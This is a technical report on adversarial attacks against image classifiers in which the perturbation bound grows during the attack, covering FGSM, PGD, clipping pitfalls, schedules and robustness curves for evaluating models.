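# Adversarial attacks with a growing perturbation budget

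## What a perturbation budget is and what it means to grow it

An adversarial attack slightly alters an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly, so that the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They changed photographs so little that the difference was hard to see, and the image classifier AlexNet then labelled several of them "ostrich". Adversarial changes to handwritten digits brought accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, so general sensitivity to noise does not explain the effect.

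Let x be the original input, y its correct label, and δ the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered input and x. The perturbation budget, or bound, ε is the largest allowed size of δ. Usually the tester chooses ε before the attack starts and keeps it constant. An attack with a growing budget starts with a small ε and increases it as it runs. The aim is to succeed with a smaller, less visible change than the full budget would allow.

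An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model including its weights, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs (partial knowledge is grey-box). Black-box attacks can still work because perturbations often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples computed on one network also fooled others, even some trained on entirely separate data. Most robustness tests still assume white-box access. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TabAttackBench* that this shows the worst case.

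Attacks can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong label, or targeted, succeeding only with a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The distinction matters most when a model has many similar classes. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore also aimed for the label the model rated least likely, such as "airplane" for a photo of a dog.

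### Norms and units

Limiting the size of a perturbation requires a way to measure it. For example, if an attack changes three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 147 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, then the perturbation is δ = (4, −3, 0). The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. If the attack also changes the third pixel by 4, the L∞ norm stays at 4 and the L2 norm rises to about 6.4. An L∞ bound limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change.

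A value of ε is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 gives an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 443.

The meaning of ε also depends on the scale used for pixel values. An 8-bit pixel can take 256 values, and image models commonly receive those values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest change a pixel can show is 1/255, or about 0.0039. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives ε = 8/255 as an example of a predefined budget, which lets each value move by up to eight steps. Kurakin and colleagues count in whole steps, so their ε = 16 is 16/255 in the other notation. The best-known value in the field, ε = .007, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to fool the classifier GoogLeNet. It equals one 8-bit step after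 that network's own conversion of pixels to real numbers, but would be nearly two steps on the 0-to-1 scale.

Attack software works with real numbers, so it can change a pixel by less than one step. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that a perturbation can fool a model that accepts 32-bit inputs and yet be too small for an 8-bit image to hold. This matters for a budget that starts near zero, because saving the image in 8 bits erases any change of less than half a step.

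### Three attacks with a fixed bound

Almost every growing-budget attack modifies one of three older methods, all of which use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is high when the model's answer for x is far from the label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

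$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of the entry gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss. The attack moves every value with a nonzero entry by exactly ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation within the L∞ bound could raise it more. The linear case also explains why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose a model computes a score w·x from n input values, and the weights in w have average magnitude m. Adding ε·sign(w) to the input raises the score by εmn. The bound ε doesn't depend on n, but the effect on the score grows with n, and images have thousands of values.

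*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version of the attack as x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), which subtracts the gradient-sign term instead of adding it and replaces the label y with the target label t. Both versions can push pixel values outside the legal range, so clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

One step follows one straight line, and a neural network's loss is not linear. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

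$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\,\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here α is the step size, and the clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which is 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is slightly more than the number of iterations needed to change a pixel value by ε.

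They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128. The one-step method halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 at the smallest bounds, but larger bounds barely reduced it further until ε = 32. Accuracy fell close to zero by ε = 128, but by then the noise had also ruined the images for people. The iterative method produced better adversarial images than the one-step method below ε = 48 and stopped improving after that. Success therefore does not grow in proportion to the budget, and the gain from a larger budget depends on the attack.

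Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 \text{ random in } x + S$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, the projection clips each coordinate, so with a bound of 3, the perturbation (4, −3, 0) becomes (3, −3, 0). For the L2 norm with the same bound, it multiplies the whole perturbation by 3/5, giving (2.4, −1.8, 0). Mądry and colleagues regard the iterative method as essentially PGD. In practice, they add a random starting point and restart from many such points in case one run gets stuck. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around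 each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations. The conjecture is about a fixed allowed set and may not hold for a set that changes size during the run.

Two published descriptions of these methods could mislead someone who implements them. He et al. call the basic iterative method a special case of PGD without explicit projection, but its clipping step is exactly the L∞ projection. More seriously, You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, print the PGD update with the allowed region centred on the current point x_t. It should be centred on the original x, even when the bound changes. Code that implements the formula as printed would limit each step but not the total perturbation. This is probably a slip, since You and Lee state the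 underlying problem correctly.

### Highest loss or smallest change

All three methods search for the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Cinà and colleagues call these fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the model's answer is no longer y. Cinà and colleagues derive both from the trade-off between a high loss and a small perturbation. An attacker cannot get the best of both, so must fix one and optimise the other.

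The minimum-norm problem is the older of the two in this literature. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version with the L2 norm in 2013. They could not solve it exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searched over the weight. The later Carlini–Wagner attack refines this method with a modified binary search. Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as powerful but often much slower than others.

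Leaving part of the budget unused doesn't help a fixed-budget attack, so its perturbations typically lie right at the bound, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes, whereas those of minimum-norm attacks usually lie inside it.

The problems are nevertheless closely connected. Any perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 5/255, so enlarging the bound never rules out a perturbation. Each input that the model can be made to get wrong therefore has a threshold below which no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer and above which at least one does. This threshold, which Serban and colleagues call point-wise robustness, is also the answer to the minimum-norm problem. Solving the fixed-budget problem at 1/255, then at 2/255, and so on until the first success locates the threshold to within 1/255.

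An attack with a growing budget raises its perturbation bound during a single run. The bound at iteration or stage t is ε_t, and the final bound, the largest allowed, is ε_max. At any moment the attack is an ordinary fixed-budget attack under ε_t, and the run as a whole gives a rough answer to the minimum-norm problem.

Growing the budget until an attack succeeds gives only an upper bound on the threshold, the smallest budget at which an adversarial perturbation exists. If the attack fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 5/255, the threshold is at most 5/255, but it could still be 4/255 or lower, because gradient attacks can miss perturbations that exist. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about dedicated minimum-norm attacks, since every distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum.

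The bound can also move down. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes a method that alternates between updating the perturbation with a projected-gradient step and adjusting ε to bring the constraint closer to the point where the model's answer changes. With the one-step method, an attacker who succeeds at one ε can also look for a smaller value that still works, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the result may not be minimal, since the search runs along a single direction.

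### Three things called dynamic

This report is about a perturbation bound that changes during an attack on one input. "Dynamic" can also refer to two other changes, and confusing the three leads people to cite evidence for the wrong one.

The step size α controls how fast the perturbation can change, while the budget limits its total size. The two are easy to confuse because perturbations also grow in ordinary attacks with a fixed bound. Under the basic iterative method with α = 1 and ε = 16, no pixel can have changed by more than t after t iterations, so the perturbation needs at least 16 iterations to reach the bound. A growing bound therefore constrains such an attack only if it rises more slowly than the steps would otherwise enlarge the perturbation. PGD's random start removes this gradual growth because, for an image with thousands of pixels, a random point in the allowed region already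 has an L∞ norm close to ε.

The third usage comes from adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the training data and teaches the model to answer correctly on the results. The developer may use a small ε in the first epochs (passes through the training data) and a larger one later. Each attack can still have a fixed bound. Because this process produces a different model instead of measuring an existing one, a finding that rising bounds help training is not evidence that they help testing. The step size can also change in training. You and Lee describe two methods, FGSM-CKPT and ATAS, that vary it to make training more stable.

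### What a tester gets from it

An attack with one fixed bound shows only whether it succeeded on each input. At ε = 8/255, a success that takes a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that takes 7/255. A growing bound also gives the size d of the perturbation at which the attack succeeded on each image. The tester can then estimate the attack success rate at any bound ε up to ε_max as the share of images with d ≤ ε.

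This is useful because the choice of bound can determine which model looks more robust. In a made-up example, the smallest perturbations that fool model A on five images are 2, 3, 3, 12 and 14 steps, and those that fool model B are 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. At ε = 8, A withstands the attack on two images and B on none. At ε = 4, A still withstands it on two, but B withstands it on all five.

Rankings of real models also change with ε. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a single reference ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 defences on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. They argue that testers should report robustness as a curve over ε.

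A tester can also get such a curve by repeating a fixed-budget attack at many bounds, as Kurakin and colleagues did, but each bound requires a complete run. An attack with a growing bound approximates the curve in one run, with a resolution limited by the size of the steps by which the bound grew. Each distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would fool the model, so the curve overstates the model's robustness wherever the attack was weak.

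## Clipping to a bound that moves

A growing budget needs only a small change to the basic iterative method: the limit used in the clip now depends on the iteration. Let x₀ = x be the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and let ε_t be the bound that applies while iteration t turns x_{t−1} into x_t. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, g_t = ∇ₓL(x_{t−1}, y).
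2. Move every value by the step size: z_t = x_{t−1} + α·sign(g_t).
3. Subtract the original x from z_t and cut each entry of the difference back into the interval from −ε_t to ε_t. The result is the perturbation δ_t.
4. Add δ_t to x and cut each value back into the range from 0 to 255. The result is x_t.
5. Run the model on x_t. If the answer is wrong, return x_t and stop.
6. Otherwise choose ε_{t+1}, which is at least ε_t and at most ε_max.

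The last step can follow many rules. For example, the attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) multiplies the bound by a constant factor until it succeeds or reaches the largest bound.

The attack tests for success after both clips because z_t may lie outside the bound, where a success would not count. The bound grows only after the test, so the logged ε_t is the bound under which the attack found x_t. Code that enlarges the bound before recording it will overstate the bound for every success by one increment. If the attack starts from a random point, as PGD does, that point should lie within ε₁. A random start drawn from the full ε_max would mostly end up on the edge of the smaller bound after the first clip.

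Kurakin and colleagues write both clips as a single expression. With a moving bound it becomes

$$x_t = \min\{255,\; x + \varepsilon_t,\; \max\{0,\; x - \varepsilon_t,\; z_t\}\}$$

for each pixel value. The inner maximum raises a value that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that is too high. Under the L∞ norm the order of the two clips makes no difference, because each cuts a single number back into an interval and both intervals contain the original value. If the original is 250, the bound is 8 and a step leads to 260, clipping to the bound first gives 258 and then 255, while clipping to the pixel range first gives 255 at once. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025), which attacks networks that enlarge images, clips to the valid range first and gets the same result as it would in the other order.

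### The bound stays centred on the original

Step 3 measures the change from the original image x. If the code instead measures it from the current image x_{t−1}, as in You and Lee's printed update, the clip limits only the latest step. A sign step never moves a value by more than α, so the clip does nothing when α ≤ ε_t. A pixel value whose gradient sign stays the same then keeps moving by α per iteration until it reaches 0 or 255. With α = 2 and an intended bound of 8, it can change by 40 in 20 iterations.

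The same error appears in *DASH* (2025), which combines several existing attacks into one. It correctly states the limit as ‖x_a − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x_a is the adversarial image and x is the clean input, but then describes projecting onto a ball centred at x_a. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) correctly centres the ball at x in its update.

Clipping around the wrong image is an easier mistake to make with a growing bound than with a fixed one. An obvious way to program a growing bound is to call a fixed-budget attack several times, with a larger ε each time, and pass each result to the next call. But the attack routine usually treats the image it receives as the original, so calls with bounds of 2, 4 and 8 can together change a pixel value by 14 instead of at most 8. To prevent this, the routine has to accept the starting image and the original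 as separate inputs. Comparing the largest entry of |x_t − x| with ε_t after every iteration catches the mistake.

Another safeguard is to store the perturbation instead of the image. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) does this for L∞ attacks. δ starts at zero, and each iteration adds α·sign(g), then clips every entry to between −ε and ε. The centre of the clipping range therefore stays at zero. For images, the code must also recompute δ after clipping to the pixel range, because otherwise the stored δ can grow larger than the actual change to the image. For example, if a pixel's original value is 254 and its stored change is 8, the pixel is clipped to 255. If the gradient sign then turns negative and α = 2, the stored change falls to 6, 4 and 2 over the next three iterations while the pixel stays at 255.

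### One pixel value over eight iterations

Suppose α = 2 and the gradient signs for one pixel value are + + − + + + + +. The original value is far from 0 and 255, so only the bound causes clipping. The table shows the change from the original after each iteration, in units of 1/255.

| Iteration t | Gradient sign | Fixed bound of 8 | Growing bound ε_t = t | ε_t = t, clipped around the current image by mistake |
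|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | + | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | − | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | + | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | + | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | + | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | + | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | + | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Clipping to the growing bound cuts the change from 2 to 1 in the first iteration and from 3 to 2 in the second. The negative sign then returns the value to its original level while the bound keeps rising, so clipping changes nothing from iteration 3 to iteration 6. In the last two iterations, it cuts the change from 8 to 7 and from 9 to 8. Clipping around the wrong centre gives a final change of 11, although the bound never exceeds 8.

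Both correct versions end at a change of 8 after all eight iterations, so in this example the growing bound reduces distortion only if the attack stops early. Stopping after iteration 4, for instance, leaves a change of 2 under the growing bound and 4 under the fixed one.

Even that comparison overstates the growing bound's advantage, because it stops both attacks at the same iteration. An attack with early stopping runs until it succeeds, and one that makes smaller changes may need more iterations. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer once this value has changed by at least 5. Both attacks then succeed with a change of 6, the fixed-bound attack at iteration 5 and the growing-bound attack at iteration 6. If the model needs a change of at least 7, the fixed bound gives 8 at iteration 6 and the growing bound gives 7 at iteration 7. Across all whole-number thresholds from 1 to 8, the growing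 bound ends with a smaller change only for thresholds of 1 and 7, and by a single step each time. A fixed-bound attack with small steps can also return a small change if it stops early.

The example covers only one pixel, so it doesn't establish what happens across a whole image. It also assumes that the gradient signs are the same in both attacks. In a real attack, the two images differ after the first iteration, so their gradients may differ too. The attacks can then produce different perturbations even if both reach ε_max.

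### When the bound has no effect

Let d_t be the change in one pixel value after t iterations, starting from d₀ = 0, and let α_t be the step size at iteration t. A sign step increases |d| by at most α_t. Neither clip can increase |d|, because both intervals contain the original value. So |d_t| is at most |d_{t−1}| + α_t, and it is also at most ε_t. Applying this from the first iteration onwards gives

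$$|d_t| \le \min(\varepsilon_t,\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_t)$$

With a constant step size, the limit is the smaller of ε_t and tα. (After a random start, the size of the initial change has to be added to the sum.)

So if ε_t is at least tα at every iteration until the bound reaches ε_max, no value exceeds the growing bound before then, and the attack produces the same images as one with a fixed bound of ε_max. In the example above, ε_t = 2t with a maximum of 8 would give the same values as the fixed-bound column.

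A tester can easily choose a growing bound that has no effect by accident. A common step size is the final bound divided by the number of iterations T, which is just enough for a value to reach the bound at the end. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack* gives this as the traditional PGD update. If the tester adds a bound ε_t that also rises by ε_max/T per iteration, the steps always sum to ε_t and the bound never changes anything. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* found that these constant steps worked poorly and replaced them with steps of ε/t, which start large and shrink. The first step alone can reach the final bound, so a bound that starts lower would clip it immediately.

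A growing bound restricts an iterative attack more when the attack takes larger steps. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, ran the iterative method with α = 10 for 20 iterations on images of stop signs. With steps of that size, a pixel value can change by 51, the bound they chose for their one-step attack, within six iterations. A bound that rose by 10 per iteration until it reached 51 would have the same effect as a fixed bound of 51. A bound that rose evenly to 51 over all 20 iterations would increase by only about 2.6 per iteration, so it would limit any pixel value that kept moving in one direction.

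When the bound rises in stages, a value at the old bound needs (new bound − old bound)/α iterations, rounded up, to reach the new one, where α is the step size. If the bound jumps from 2 to 8 and α = 2, that takes three iterations. If the next increase comes after only two, the attack never reaches 8, so its failure at that stage doesn't show that the model withstands a change of 8.

If the steps add up to less than the bound, their sum is the effective budget. *AdvAD* (2025), a paper on barely visible attacks, tested PGD with shrinking steps and varied a factor η that sets the size of the first step. A larger η made the attack succeed more often but also made the changes easier to see, and with η = 10⁻⁵ the attack failed on all the models. We would expect this pattern if the steps were limiting the change. A tester who reports only ε_max for such an attack may therefore be reporting a limit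 far larger than the actual perturbation.

### Why the L2 norm behaves differently

With a growing bound, the L2 projection multiplies the whole perturbation by a factor that depends on ε_t:

$$\delta_t = (z_t - x)\cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon_t}{\|z_t - x\|_2}\right)$$

Suppose the L2 bound is 5 and the perturbation is (3, 4, 0), which has a norm of exactly 5. The next step adds 2 to the third value, giving (3, 4, 2), which has a norm of about 5.39. The projection multiplies this by about 0.93 and returns about (2.79, 3.71, 1.86), so the first two values shrink even though the step did not change them. If the bound had first grown to 5.4, the projection would not have changed any of the three values. A larger L2 bound therefore lets the attack alter new pixels without shrinking its earlier changes. Under L∞, each value is clipped separately, so altering one pixel never shrinks the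 change to another.

The order of the two clips now matters as well. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tries to make models that describe images produce needlessly long answers. It rescales the perturbation to fit the L2 bound and then clips the image to its valid range. Suppose two pixels have original values of 254 and 100, the bound is 5, and the proposed change is (6, 8), which has a norm of 10. Rescaling gives (3, 4). The first pixel can rise only to 255, so the range clip leaves (1, 4), whose norm of about 4.1 is less than the bound allows. In the opposite order, the range clip gives (1, 8) and rescaling then gives about (0.62, 4.96), which uses the full 5. Both results satisfy both limits, but the allowed change nearest to (6, 8) is about (1, 4.90).

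The sum-of-steps limit still holds if the code gives each step an L2 length of α. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking* does this by normalising each step before projecting. Wang and colleagues instead multiply an estimated gradient by a constant, so their steps vary in length. As a result, one cannot predict from ε_t and the constant alone whether a growing bound would have any effect.

After t steps of size α, the L2 norm of the perturbation is usually less than tα. It equals tα only if all the steps point the same way. If each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the norm is √t·α, by Pythagoras' theorem. With α = 2, the perturbation reaches a norm of 8 after 4 steps in the same direction or 16 steps at right angles. An L2 bound can therefore grow much more slowly than tα without ever clipping the perturbation.

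*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that needs only the model's output probabilities. SimBA picks a random direction from a set of mutually perpendicular ones and tries adding a step of size α along it. If this doesn't lower the probability of the correct label, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. It never uses a direction twice, so after T iterations the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most √T·α, with equality if every direction produced a step.

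SimBA's distortion grows as it runs and stops growing once the model's answer changes, although the attack has no schedule for the bound. Guo and colleagues used α = 0.2 and at most 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks, which limits the L2 norm to 20. For targeted attacks they allowed 30,000 iterations, which raises the limit to about 34.6. Halving α would allow four times as many iterations under the same limit. In the version of SimBA that changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, no value changes more than once, so the L∞ norm reaches 0.2 with the first successful step and stays there while the L2 norm continues to rise.

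### Rounding to 8-bit values

Saving an image in 8 bits erases changes smaller than half a step, or 0.5/255, so an attack that succeeds while ε_t is below this value works only against a model that accepts unrounded input.

Rounding can also make a change too large. If the bound is 0.75 steps and a value has changed by 0.75 steps, rounding makes the change 1 step, which exceeds the bound. A whole-number bound avoids this, because a change of at most 3 steps can't round to more than 3. For 8-bit images it therefore makes sense to start the bound at 1/255 or above and raise it in whole steps. Kurakin and colleagues worked with whole pixel values and α = 1, so with a whole-number bound every intermediate image was already a valid 8-bit image.

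With smaller steps, it matters where the code rounds. If it rounds the working image after every iteration and α = 0.4, a value of 100 moves to 100.4 and returns to 100 every time. The code should keep the working image unrounded and test a rounded copy. This requires an additional run of the model per iteration, since the next gradient still comes from the unrounded image. Some software also converts to whole numbers by dropping the decimals, which enlarges negative changes and shrinks positive ones. For example, 99.9 becomes 99 and 100.9 becomes 100.

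Rounding removes more of an L2 perturbation, because a large L2 norm can be spread over many tiny changes. An L2 norm of 20 steps, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.36 of a step, which rounds to zero. Real perturbations are less even, so rounding removes only part of the change, and the tester should measure the norm again afterwards.

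### Clipped sign steps as a continuous path

In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) studied the iterative method as its steps become smaller and more numerous. If the steps allow a total distance T, then n iterations have a step size of τ = T/n. As n grows, the sequence of images approaches a continuous path u(t), which they call an ∞-curve of maximal slope. Along this path, no pixel value changes by more than one unit per unit of time, and the loss rises as fast as that limit allows.

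The best direction at each moment is the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. Moving in that direction raises the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Near the edge of the allowed region, some input values have to stop changing while the rest keep changing.

Weigand and colleagues' simplest convergence result covers attacks that never need clipping. They use the sum-of-steps argument to show that an attack with T = ε can't leave the allowed region. This result holds for any of the usual norms, provided that the steps and the bound use the same one. A further theorem allows the attack to continue after it reaches the bound, but only for L∞. It relies on the fact that, if the loss is treated as linear over a single iteration, taking a full sign step and then clipping gives the best point that both the step size and the bound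 allow. This is true because both limits are boxes, so each pixel value can be handled separately. With L2 balls, stepping and then projecting can miss the best allowed point, and they say that other norms would need a more refined analysis.

The theorems require a smooth loss, which networks with the common ReLU activation don't strictly have. They also guarantee convergence only for a suitable sequence of shrinking step sizes. The limit may not be unique. If the loss depends on only one of two pixels, the other can move or stay still without affecting how fast the loss rises, so several paths satisfy the definition.

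None of the theorems covers a bound that changes during the attack. Weigand and colleagues build the bound into the function that the attack minimises, which equals the negative loss inside the allowed region and infinity outside it. This function stays fixed throughout the attack, but a moving ε_t would change it. The simple result with T = ε still applies if the steps never take the perturbation past ε_t, but then the growing bound has no effect.

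The single-iteration result carries over more usefully, because it requires only that the current image lie within the bound used for the next clip. A growing bound always satisfies this, since an image within ε_{t−1} is also within ε_t. Each iteration of a growing L∞ attack is therefore still the best possible one for its own bound, in the same linear sense. If a shrinking bound leaves the current image outside the new limit, the clip has to undo earlier changes as well as trim the latest step. For a bound that rises in a few separate stages, the convergence proof could probably be repeated for each stage, but Weigand and colleagues do not attempt this.

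## Choosing a schedule in advance

With a preset schedule, the tester fixes every bound before the attack starts, and the model's answers determine only when the attack stops. Other rules raise or lower the bound depending on whether the attack is succeeding. Few published attacks seem to clip perturbations to a bound that grows on a preset schedule. The clearest example is the 2019 attack based on the Wasserstein distance. Several related methods increase something other than the bound.

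### Linear, geometric and staged growth

Let b_k be the bound after k increases, starting from ε_min. Linear growth adds a constant h each time, and geometric growth multiplies by a constant factor γ greater than 1:

$$b_k = \min(\varepsilon_{max},\; \varepsilon_{min} + kh) \qquad \text{or} \qquad b_k = \min(\varepsilon_{max},\; \varepsilon_{min}\,\gamma^k)$$

The attack can raise the bound at every iteration or hold it for m iterations at a time. In the second case, the bound at iteration t is

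$$\varepsilon_t = b_k \quad \text{with} \quad k = \lfloor (t-1)/m \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With m = 10, the attack uses ε_min for the first ten iterations and b₁ for the next ten.

Linear growth gives the same precision in pixel steps everywhere, while geometric growth gives the same precision in proportion to the bound. A geometric schedule can't start from zero, because multiplying zero by γ gives zero. Its increases also get larger. With γ = 1.5, the bound rises by half a pixel step from 1 and by five pixel steps from 10, so later stages need more iterations if the step size is constant. The tester should either choose m to suit the last increase or make the step size proportional to the current bound.

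### The Wasserstein attack

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter measure perturbations by how much brightness they move and how far. They rescale the image so that its pixel values sum to 1. To turn one image into another, they multiply each amount of brightness moved by the distance it moves in pixels and add up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a small change on this measure, although it can change individual pixel values by the maximum amount.

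The attack is PGD with a projection onto the set of images within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. On MNIST, it starts at ε = 0.3 and multiplies ε by 1.1 every 10 iterations until it succeeds or reaches 200 iterations. On CIFAR-10, it starts at ε = 0.001, uses a factor of 1.17 and runs for up to 400 iterations. The paper describes the increases as part of a single PGD run, so the attack continues from its latest perturbation when ε grows.

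Wong and colleagues give the largest bounds as 2 for MNIST and 0.53 for CIFAR-10, but the attack probably never used either. The MNIST bound rises every 10 iterations, so in 200 iterations it can rise only 19 times before the last 10, reaching 0.3 × 1.1¹⁹, or about 1.83. A twentieth increase would come after the attack had finished. Some of their additional MNIST results do end at 1.83. If the CIFAR-10 bound also rose every 10 iterations, the 0.53 figure includes the same extra increase, and the largest bound used was about 0.46. Anyone who copies the schedule should report the bound from the last iteration, because counting an extra increase overstates it by the full growth factor.

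Increasing ε, the bound on Wasserstein distance, produced a curve of accuracy against ε for each model. The attack fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on 50% of images at ε = 0.5 and 94% at ε = 1, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on 25% at ε = 0.01 and 97% at ε = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 model with provable protection against L∞ changes of up to 2/255 was much harder to fool. Its accuracy was only 66% on unaltered images but still 61% at ε = 0.1.

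These curves depend on the attack's other settings as well as on the schedule. An exact projection would be too slow, so the attack uses an approximate one that smooths the result. With too much smoothing, the attack needed a larger ε or found no adversarial example. Wong and colleagues also limited how far brightness could move in the projection. When it could move within a 5 × 5 block of pixels, the attack eventually reduced the L∞-protected MNIST model's accuracy to 0%, but with a 3 × 3 block, accuracy was still 41% at ε = 1.83. Testing only the smaller block would have made the model seem far more robust than it was.

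Wong and colleagues also used a growing bound to train models. They were concerned about a "robustness cliff", where a model trained against attacks at one ε loses much of its accuracy when an attacker uses a slightly larger one. During training, the attack therefore raised the bound until it found an adversarial example or reached ε_max, and the model trained on the first example found. Inputs that were harder to attack thus contributed larger perturbations. Wong and colleagues expected this to extend robustness beyond a single threshold without forcing the model to learn from "impossible" examples. To save time, they used 50 iterations and coarser schedules, with the bound growing by a factor of 1.4 every 5 iterations from 0.1 to 2.1 on MNIST, and by a factor of 1.5 from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10.

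The CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 76% accuracy at a distance of 0.1, compared with 3% for the ordinary model, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 81% instead of 95%. These results show that training against the Wasserstein attack helps, but not that the growing bound was responsible. Testing that would require a comparison with a model trained against the same attack at a fixed ε, which the experiments did not include.

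### What a finer schedule costs

Suppose a tester wants to cover L∞ bounds from 1/255 to 16/255. A geometric schedule that multiplies the bound by γ at each step needs ln(16)/ln(γ) increases, rounded up. With γ = 1.1, it needs 30 increases, the last of which is shortened to end at 16/255. Let ε* be the smallest bound at which this attack would succeed. If the attack fails at every bound below ε* and succeeds at every bound above it, the first success on this schedule comes at a bound less than 10% above ε*.

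Steps of 1/255 need only 15 increases, but they are less precise when ε* is small. If ε* is just above 1/255, the attack first succeeds at 2/255, an overshoot of almost 100%, compared with less than 7% if ε* is just above 15/255.

Binary search instead starts in the middle of the range, with a complete fixed-budget attack at 8/255. It moves to the lower half after a success or the upper half after a failure, and repeats. With 16 levels, it finds the lowest successful level in four runs if the tester already knows that the attack works at 16/255. Otherwise it may need a fifth run to check that level.

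A tester can also double the bound until the attack succeeds and then search between the last failure and the first success. In the worst case, the attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16, and three more runs find the smallest successful bound between 9 and 16.

| Method, from 1/255 to 16/255 | Most bounds tried | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.1 | 31 | 10% |
| Add 1/255 | 16 | Almost 100% at the low end, 7% at the high end |
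| Double | 5 | Almost 100% |
| Double, then binary search in whole steps | 8 | Same as adding 1/255 |
| Binary search in whole steps | 5 | Same as adding 1/255 |

For 8-bit images, much of the extra precision of the 1.1 schedule is useless, because bounds of 1, 1.1 and 1.9 steps all allow exactly the same images. The schedule's first eight bounds are below 2, so all eight stages allow changes of at most one step. Later the schedule jumps from 11.9 to 13.1 and never tests a bound of 12. Adding 1/255 at each stage takes less computation and is exact here, because the smallest successful bound is a whole number of steps. Small factors make more sense for models that accept unrounded inputs, or for measures like the Wasserstein distance that have no natural smallest step.

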